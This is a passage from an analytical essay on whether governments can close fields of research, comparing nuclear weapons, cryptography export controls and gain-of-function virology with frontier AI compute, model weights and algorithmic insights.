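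GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's system. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile by GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work.

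Researchers outside GCHQ arrived at public-key cryptography within seven years of Ellis's report and four years of Cocks's, and no leak is known to have given them the idea. Classification kept GCHQ's papers secret, but it could not stop mathematicians elsewhere from making the same discovery. Using a rediscovered cipher takes only a computer, whereas a country that rediscovered how a nuclear bomb works would still need uranium to build one.

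### Letters, secrecy orders and voluntary review

The first attempt to restrict open research on cryptography may not have been official. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, who worked for the NSA but did not say so, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He warned that researchers who presented cryptographic work at an upcoming symposium might break the arms export regulations, which covered encryption equipment and related technical data.

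The IEEE left the authors to decide what to do. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months while its lawyers considered the matter. Hellman spoke at the symposium anyway and also presented the work of two graduate students, who had more to lose from a prosecution. The NSA denied having prompted the letter, and the Senate intelligence committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that applying the regulations to cryptographers' publications would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the regulations stayed in force.

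That spring the government also used the Invention Secrecy Act, under which it can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. One order went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, who had designed a cipher device. Another went to Carl Nicolai, who had developed a voice scrambler with three partners in Seattle. Both men faced prison if they discussed their inventions. Davida's university protested publicly, and the press took up both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order within weeks and Nicolai's in October.

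The Act was poorly suited to controlling a science because it affects only people who apply for patents. It therefore penalised inventors who had submitted their work to the government, but did not cover researchers who simply published.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, argued publicly that cryptographic publishing needed some restriction. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics to discuss the issue with the agency, and in February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication and could ignore any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

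Voluntary review worked less well for cryptography in the 1980s than it had for Breit's committee in 1940, because cryptographers had no wartime enemy to fear and their papers could circulate without an editor. In 1989 Xerox submitted two ciphers designed by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish them. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. A reviewer then gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

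### Soviet scientists and American universities

Cryptography was part of a wider dispute over whether the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through American science. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* dates the dispute to a 1976 report of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, led the study, which argued that export controls should focus more on know-how and less on finished products. Students, visitors and conference speakers carry know-how, so officials turned their attention to universities.

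Officials began to apply this reasoning as relations with Moscow worsened after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1980 the Commerce Department told the organisers of a small meeting on computer memory to exclude scientists from the Soviet bloc. The State Department asked universities to limit what visiting Soviet scholars could see. In 1981 the presidents of five leading universities protested that export rules written for industrial equipment could not govern teaching and open research. In 1982 authors withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected.

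The National Academy of Sciences then set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel had access to intelligence briefings and reported in September 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but that very little of it came through open science and the universities compared with espionage and trade, both legal and illegal. The panel wanted strict control of a few sensitive areas and openness elsewhere. The administration remained concerned, and the White House (1983) ordered a national review of efforts to keep strategic technology from Communist countries.

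President Reagan largely settled the university question in National Security Decision Directive 189, signed on 21 September 1985. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers federally funded *fundamental research* at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A few days later, the White House (1985) said that the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the information.

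COGR, an association of American research universities, explained to its members that in practice an agency should decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant. The directive was meant to abolish the middle category in which work was unclassified but officials still asked authors to withdraw their papers. In an editorial, Physics Today called the directive a milestone but wanted to see how agencies would apply it.

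The protection is limited because it is a presidential policy that a later president can revoke, and because it allows restrictions imposed by statute, such as export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. COGR later cited Congress's removal of all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's export rules as an example of how a statute could override the policy. The general policy survived, and the Defense Department has told its agencies to follow it, in a memorandum that AAU published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

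The definition of fundamental research also excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A federally funded university paper on training AI models qualifies, but a method that an AI company keeps secret does not.

### Software as a munition

In the 1990s the dispute over cryptography moved from papers to products. Encryption software was on the US Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence. In practice, a company could easily export a mass-market program only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one such key for the export version of the Netscape browser by trying possible keys on spare computers for eight days.

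Export rules treated the same information differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing source code (the human-readable form of a program), but required a licence for a disk with the same code. After Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and copies soon spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Volunteers later exported new versions of PGP legally by printing the code as books and scanning them in Europe.

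Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing rules in court. He had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. When he asked the State Department, it told him he needed a licence. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the rules were a prior restraint on his speech because they prevented him from teaching the algorithm, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. A federal district judge agreed in 1996, and again in 1997 after the rules were revised. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one.

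Mark and Scher are right that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. The panel had expressly left open whether the Constitution protects object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because Snuffle was source code. Mark and Scher write that the court denied object code this protection, and that error weakens their argument that the Constitution is unlikely to protect model weights.

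The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. Two years later the government dropped that condition. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. New rules in January 2000 let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review, and let anyone post public source code after notifying the government.

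Encryption software was easy to copy, so the controls never fully contained it. PGP was abroad by the early 1990s, but the restrictions lasted most of another decade. Meanwhile, they constrained large software companies, which could not smuggle their products or publish them anonymously. Many foreign users relied on the weak encryption that came with their browser. Some servers still accepted export-grade keys long after 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use this to break into supposedly secure connections.

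Commercial demand probably did most to end the controls. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American companies had a large financial interest in selling it. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the restrictions. The companies' best argument was that foreign encryption was already available. That year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so an American firm refused an export licence often lost the sale, while the customer could still get encryption elsewhere. Litigation mattered less to the companies, but the government had already lost three times in court over public source code, which helps explain why the 2000 rules treated it so generously.

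### Two papers on bird flu

Virologists first faced a comparable attempt in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003. Nearly all had caught it from birds, and it hardly ever spread between people. Two groups with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether it could become able to spread easily between people.

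Both groups used ferrets, which catch and spread influenza much as humans do. Fouchier's team made three mutations in a virus from an Indonesian patient, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times so that it could adapt. It then spread through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages. As few as five changes to the virus's proteins seemed to be enough. Kawaoka's team built a hybrid from a mutated H5N1 surface protein and seven genes of the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and this also spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died. The experiments showed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals with few changes, but not how it would behave in people.

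Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the government passed its recommendation to the journals as a request. Influenza researchers around the world agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause eventually lasted a year.

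Redaction raised the question of who should receive the missing details. Public health laboratories wanted the list of mutations so they could check wild viruses for them. The government tried to design a system for sharing the details with approved researchers, but export law and freedom of information law hindered this. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

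The board reconsidered revised manuscripts at the end of March, after hearing more about how the viruses behaved in ferrets and how the data could help surveillance. It voted 18–0 to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that the meeting's agenda had favoured this result.

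The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, because it considered sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States an export of controlled technology under European rules on dual-use goods. He objected that the rules exempt basic research but applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days. *Science* published the paper in June 2012. The medical centre challenged the requirement, and in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that Fouchier had needed a licence, partly because his aim was too practical for the exemption. An appeals court set aside the ruling in 2015 without deciding whether a licence had been required.

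The Dutch demand was legally stronger than the American board's request, because Fouchier risked prosecution if he ignored it, but it came only after scientists at several meetings had learned the main results. Neither government had any control over the research until the manuscripts were ready, and by then even partial secrecy required cooperation from authors, editors and health agencies in several countries.

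### From a funding pause to a funding ban

After 2012, American policy shifted its focus from publication to the experiments themselves. *Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new or enhanced property, and the disputed kind makes a dangerous pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit. In 2014 government laboratories had a series of accidents. One exposed dozens of staff to possibly live anthrax, and in another a laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses until it had a better way to judge the risks. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

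Officials had to decide which experiments the pause covered, and critics questioned how carefully they did so. In 2016 a committee of NIH scientists reviewed proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* argues from internal emails that members discussed stricter scrutiny but let the work proceed based on assumptions. The organisation campaigns against such research, so this is one side's reading of the emails. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and required extra review for the riskiest proposals, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported.

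The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work and intended to suspend existing grants. In June it adopted a broad definition. The definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covers research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible.

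On 20 July 2026, the White House approved the permanent policy promised in the order, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026). It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, altering which hosts it infects, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A footnote extends the ban to *mirror organisms*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

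Applicants must declare in writing whether their work might fall into the banned category. If it might, an agency can fund the project only after a single federal review body is satisfied that it will stay outside that category. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist whose project unexpectedly falls into the banned category must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose current federal funding and up to five years' eligibility for life sciences grants.

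The ban comes close to closure for laboratories that depend on federal grants, but privately funded work remains lawful. According to the policy, only a new statute could stop it everywhere. Meanwhile, institutions that take federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind every year. The ban also does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor research that combines biology with AI.

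On Floyd's test, this is a borderline case of exceptional action. The government used its ordinary power to set conditions on grants and needed no emergency law. But the policy describes the research as a national security risk, and the review body will include law enforcement and national security experts and hear from intelligence agencies. Existing security institutions will therefore help decide which biology experiments the government funds.

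Microbiologists object mainly to the breadth of the definitions. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, expects the ban to weaken the country's response to outbreaks and would rather pay for safer laboratories. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to deter infectious disease research in general. Officials deny this, and the health department's online summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presents the policy as no obstacle to conducting or publishing basic and applied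 research.

The record so far partly supports the critics. The same Chinese article reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will last until agencies publish detailed guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The shorter deadline fell on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the projects as paused.

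## What makes a field of research possible to close

The US government closed nuclear weapons research for decades, failed to keep control of cryptography, and can now stop much of the riskiest virology by refusing to fund it. Officials wanted to restrict all three, so the results probably differed because the fields did. Six factors recur in their histories.

### Six factors

A state can withhold a scarce physical input, such as enriched uranium, even after the ideas have spread. Scarcity also tends to make violations detectable, because anyone who lacks the input has to build a large plant to make it. A diffusion plant is hard to hide, though a centrifuge plant can pass for an ordinary factory.

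Secrecy is easier to arrange when the knowledge has *few independent holders*, or when it passes through a few gatekeepers, such as the journal editors Breit worked with. It also depends on *slow rediscovery*, because the holders' silence is useless if others soon find the same thing, as happened with the public-key encryption that GCHQ had invented in secret.

If the *state is the main funder or buyer*, it can restrict a field by changing the terms of its grants and contracts, without threatening anyone with prison. If the field has *low civilian value*, few people will fight the restriction as software companies fought the encryption controls.

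Scarcity, detectability, few holders and slow rediscovery affect feasibility, the first of the five conditions for restriction. State funding gives the state more authority over a field, and low civilian value means the state has less to lose by restricting it. A government may therefore leave open a field that it could physically close.

| Factor | Nuclear weapons, 1940s | Gas centrifuges, 1960s | Cryptography, 1970s–90s | Risky virology, since 2011 |
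|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | Partly: special materials and parts | No | Partly: dangerous strains, secure laboratories |
| Few independent holders | Yes for bomb design, no for basic physics | Yes, in a few cooperating countries | No, once universities took it up | Partly: few groups, but common methods |
| State as main funder or buyer | Yes | Partly: some firms used their own money | Only at first | Mostly |
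| Low civilian value | Yes, until the early 1950s | No: fuel for power stations | No: online commerce by the 1990s | Partly: public health value, little revenue |
| Detectable violations | Yes: huge plants, test explosions | Poorly | Papers yes, private copies no | Poorly outside funded laboratories |
| Slow rediscovery | About four years, with spies | About fifteen years, ended by theft | About three and a half years | Almost none: two groups worked in parallel |
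| Result | Closed, then partly opened to industry | Delayed | Most controls abandoned | Federal funding banned, private work lawful |

As the rediscovery row shows, the Soviet Union took about as long to copy the bomb as American academics took to reinvent Cocks's cipher, yet nuclear weapons research stayed closed and cryptography did not. Restrictions on nuclear weapons outlasted the secret because fissile material was still scarce. Virology shows that a dominant funder can partly substitute for a scarce input as a means of control, but only where researchers depend on its money.

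Four cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, and the factors were drawn from those same cases. The table is more useful for identifying which kinds of leverage a state would have over a new field than for predicting whether the state would succeed.

### Compute, weights and insights scored separately

Frontier AI doesn't fit into a single column, because its components differ on nearly every factor except who pays.

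| Factor | Compute | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes: advanced chips | Only for running the model | Only for testing ideas |
| Few independent holders | Few makers, many owners | Few, until someone publishes the file | No |
| State as main funder or buyer | No | No | No |
| Low civilian value | No | No, but customers can use a model without its weights | No |
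| Detectable violations | Large data centres yes, small or rented clusters often not | Public release yes, quiet copying often not | Publication yes, conversation no |
| Slow rediscovery or replacement | Years, for a chip industry | Months, for an equivalent model | Often months |

Compute is the input to AI research that most resembles the nuclear case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It predicts that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities will narrow little over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Smuggling and cloud rental allow some evasion of the controls.

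Despite the resemblance, AI research is funded differently from uranium enrichment in 1944. According to the same essay, the American data centre build-out is larger than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Program at its peak, and private companies are paying for it. The US government could have closed uranium enrichment by cutting its own spending, but to close AI research it would have to forbid companies to use what they have bought, and most of their customers have nothing to do with weapons.

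Analysts also disagree about whether compute is the bottleneck. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that spending on large training runs no longer protects the leaders. His main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, using methods documented in public reports. Epoch AI thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly ten times as many. It doubts that developers can generally make up for a tenfold shortage of compute through ingenuity and copying, though it admits that the evidence is limited. Epoch AI's position seems stronger, since R1 followed a rival that had already shown what was possible, and even on Grogan's view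 a developer needs some chips.

Efficiency gains make rules based on compute go out of date. Suppose a state requires a licence for any training run on more than 10,000 advanced chips, and a new method then cuts the number of chips needed by 90%. A developer can now do the same run on 1,000 chips without a licence. The state can lower the threshold, but each reduction brings in more firms and smaller buildings that are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. A chip rule therefore works best against the newest capabilities and gradually becomes less effective against older ones.

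Model weights are easy to restrict before release and practically impossible to restrict afterwards. Most leading American developers already keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so a ban on publishing weights would do them little harm. It would do far more harm to developers whose business depends on open release.

Published model weights may still be hard to use. Kimi K3's take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla's configuration for running the model lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, and the report concludes that most people who have the weights can't run them. But they can rent access from someone who can. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from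 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that a long simulated attack on a computer network costs $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A shortage of chips makes such a model much harder to train but only slightly harder to use.

Guarding the file doesn't fully protect the capability either. A rival can put questions to a model that is on sale and train its own model on the answers, which the industry loosely calls *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation need not take much text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. Distilled models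 may do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other work. A developer can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it from the public, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access.

Grogan argues for the opposite policy. He regards open weights as the most governable arrangement because a government that holds them can run the model on its own terms, and no supplier can withdraw it. This is a good argument about securing a state's own access, but open weights don't help a state that wants to deny the model to others, which is the purpose of closure.

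Algorithmic insights look most like cryptography. The techniques that Grogan credits for DeepSeek's efficiency include activating only a small part of the model for each piece of text and doing the arithmetic at lower precision. Public technical reports describe both, so no order could make them secret again. Researchers can also spread such insights when they change employers or talk to one another.

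News of a result can leak even if its content doesn't. In November 2026 Anthropic shared with outside cryptographers and the US government drafts of a theoretical attack on *lattice-based encryption*, a method meant to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that other researchers learned of the finding after a workshop in the middle of the month. By the time the paper appeared on 30 November, people had been speculating for days that AI companies could break modern cryptography altogether. They were wrong, since the attack is wholly impractical. Evidently more people had heard the rumour than had seen the mathematics. Nobody is reported to have faced prison for talking about the finding, so a classified project might have kept the news secret more effectively.

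The components also affect one another. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and Epoch AI notes that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy from the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A state that restricts chips therefore also slows the rediscovery of ideas. If ideas leak, however, a rival can do more with the chips it has. Keeping AI closed would require controlling chips and preventing new methods from spreading, but only chip control resembles anything that worked for nuclear weapons.

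### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Many proposals for governing AI draw on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do so explicitly. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Others have called for a new Manhattan Project or a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

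The reviewed works draw quite different inferences, and only some of them are about closure. Some researchers study the 1940s to learn whether scientists can restrain a dangerous technology before it exists. Strategists borrow from deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, suggest that rival states could threaten one another's AI infrastructure to deter each other from seizing dominance through superintelligence. Others want international inspection, and a newer group draws on the safety rules for nuclear power stations.

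The proposals that come closest to closing AI research would control its inputs. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware gives governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that do not join. Baker thinks that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

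According to Hatz, critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it consists of software, that private firms lead it, that it changes quickly, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. The force of these objections varies by component. Weights and insights are much harder to control because AI is software, but this hardly affects control of chips. Private leadership and general usefulness make every kind of closure more expensive, including closure that targets chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and there is no nuclear equivalent to released weights, which let others skip the training altogether.

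Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because it can supply concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious ideas possible to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, provides one such warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to cement American dominance, and that rivals will see similar AI proposals the same way.

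This defence works for the uses Hatz describes, but not for the simpler inference that AI research can be closed because nuclear research was. That inference does require the two to be alike in the relevant ways. Her selection rules may also favour the analogy somewhat. She excluded works that discuss it without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations, so a short dismissal of the analogy would rarely have been included.

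Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, rejects the comparison between its products and nuclear weapons. He argues that huge numbers of people own Nvidia processors and use them for games, medical imaging and other ordinary purposes, whereas nobody would recommend an atomic bomb to the public. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips abroad, but he describes them correctly.

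The usual reply to Huang's charge that controlling chips makes no sense is that a chip need not be a weapon to be worth controlling. Low-enriched uranium for a power station can't explode like a bomb, but governments control it because it is a scarce input to making one. Advanced chips are a similarly scarce input to frontier AI, and the gaming cards in people's homes are poor substitutes for them in a large training run. Huang's objection is stronger when it concerns the burden on other users. Few people outside the nuclear industry needed enriched uranium, while a restriction on advanced chips affects drug companies, banks and universities. The reply leaves open whether the benefits of control justify that burden.

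### How long a secret lasts

The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, 49 months after the first American one. Holloway's estimate implies that the gap would have been six or seven years without spies. But much of that time went into building reactors and plants, so even the longer gap is weak evidence of how quickly Soviet physicists could have found the design by themselves.

RSA appeared in April 1977, 41 months after Cocks's paper of November 1973. This interval is a cleaner measure of how long rediscovery takes, because the inventors of RSA did not have to build a factory and did not know that GCHQ had discovered anything. However, very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and a more crowded field would probably have rediscovered the method sooner.

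For AI, the closest available measure is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it put the lag for the year so far at four months. Mozilla later estimated 4.4 months, based instead on the length of tasks that models can complete.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

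The lag in cyber security seems to be longer. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, but it uses different tests, so comparing it with AISI's finding can't show whether the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

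The lag of about four months does not show how long a new secrecy rule would protect an American method, because it reflects catching up by every route, including published papers, hired staff, independent invention, training on a rival's outputs and perhaps theft. A rule would block only some of these routes, and how long it protected the method would depend on how fast the others are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower could match a leader's new model in four months by training on its outputs, in six by reading papers and hiring staff, or in fifteen by working alone. An observer sees only the fastest route, so the measured lag is four months. Banning papers and hiring alone leaves the lag at four months, while cutting off access to the outputs alone raises it to six. Doing both raises it to fifteen, so the two rules together add eleven months, although neither adds more than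 two by itself. Real followers combine routes, so the effects are less tidy, but the measured lag still doesn't show how long the slowest route takes.

The published figures also measure the lag from the wrong moment for this purpose. They count from the release of a product, but a secrecy rule would apply from the discovery of a method. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also start work before the release. If a training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI supposes, Moonshot was already training Kimi K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 came out.

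Finally, the end of the interval depends on when a company chooses to publish. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay added two weeks to the open-weight lag without making Z.ai any less capable. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights altogether, the lag would keep growing, and American officials could easily mistake this for the success of their own restrictions.

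Cases where someone reproduced a particular breakthrough are better evidence about how ideas spread. After Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies released similar models within months of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, which gives both examples, suggests that rivals may move faster simply because they know a breakthrough is possible. A secrecy rule can't remove that advantage while the product is on sale.

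These cases allow a rough estimate of how long a method can stay secret. Seven months is a plausible lower figure for an idea that others know is possible but must work out largely by themselves. The 41 months between Cocks and RSA are a plausible upper figure for an idea that nobody knows to look for. AI has far more researchers and money than cryptography had in the 1970s, so a method would probably stay secret for closer to seven months than 41, and for less time if it was already half public. Some methods will stay secret longer, particularly those that show their value only in very large experiments. A rival with a tenth of the chips might take years to find one.

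## AI as a weapon and AI as an industry

The value of a few months of secrecy depends on what a state wants the technology for. Officials who see general AI as a weapon want to deny it to rivals, keep its workings secret and make sure their own forces can always use it. Those who see it as an industry want domestic companies to sell it abroad, other businesses to adopt it and private investors to keep funding it. They also want to protect trade secrets, since a method earns less once a foreign competitor has copied it.

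| Component | Policy if AI is mainly a weapon | Policy if AI is mainly an industry |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Keep advanced chips from rivals | Sell chips widely |
| Model weights | Guard the file and secure the state's own access | Guard the file, or publish it to win users |
| Algorithmic insights | Classify them | Protect them as trade secrets |
| Release to users | Approve each group of users | Sell to anyone who pays |
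| Ownership | Enough control to guarantee supply | Private capital, perhaps with a public share of profits |

The two views agree most about unpublished weights and methods, which under either view should be kept from foreign competitors. The main conflict is over selling chips and access to finished models, because the same sale can bring in revenue and strengthen a rival.

### The argument for decisive advantage

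Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, used the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A government might act on a weaker claim, such as that AI could settle a war over Taiwan. Either way, the argument needs four premises:

1. At some level of capability, AI would let its holder defeat any rival, for example by disabling the rival's networks and weapons or by inventing better ones.
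2. One state, or a developer under its control, will reach that level well before the others.
3. The leader can turn the capability into usable power before anyone catches up.
4. Rivals cannot prevent this in time through theft, sabotage or the threat of retaliation.

If all four hold, coming second could be as bad as coming last, and a state has good reason to secure its own lead and restrict what others can learn or buy.

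Nobody has tested the first premise, and nuclear-armed submarines are an obvious problem for it because they are very hard to find. The second premise depends on how far ahead the leader is. A lag of about four months between closed and open-weight models would leave little time to build anything.

The American nuclear monopoly is a reason for caution about the third premise. It lasted four years, but the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and never used its lead to dominate the Soviet Union. On the fourth premise, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another by threatening AI infrastructure, which assumes that rivals could see a bid for dominance coming and stop it.

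### Invention or adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines how past industrial revolutions changed the ranking of states. He finds that countries rose less by dominating the newest industries, which is the usual explanation, than by widely adopting *general-purpose technologies*, meaning those that many industries can use, such as electricity and computers.

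In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing and the country's large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and much of the chip industry. Computers spread further through the American economy, and Japan fell behind.

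If AI follows this pattern, a government should train people to use it and help ordinary firms adopt it. Keeping the best model secret would gain little, and a restriction that also kept domestic users from the model could do harm. But Ding's evidence concerns economic growth over decades. A technology could take 30 years to transform the economy and still give one side a brief military advantage to exploit.

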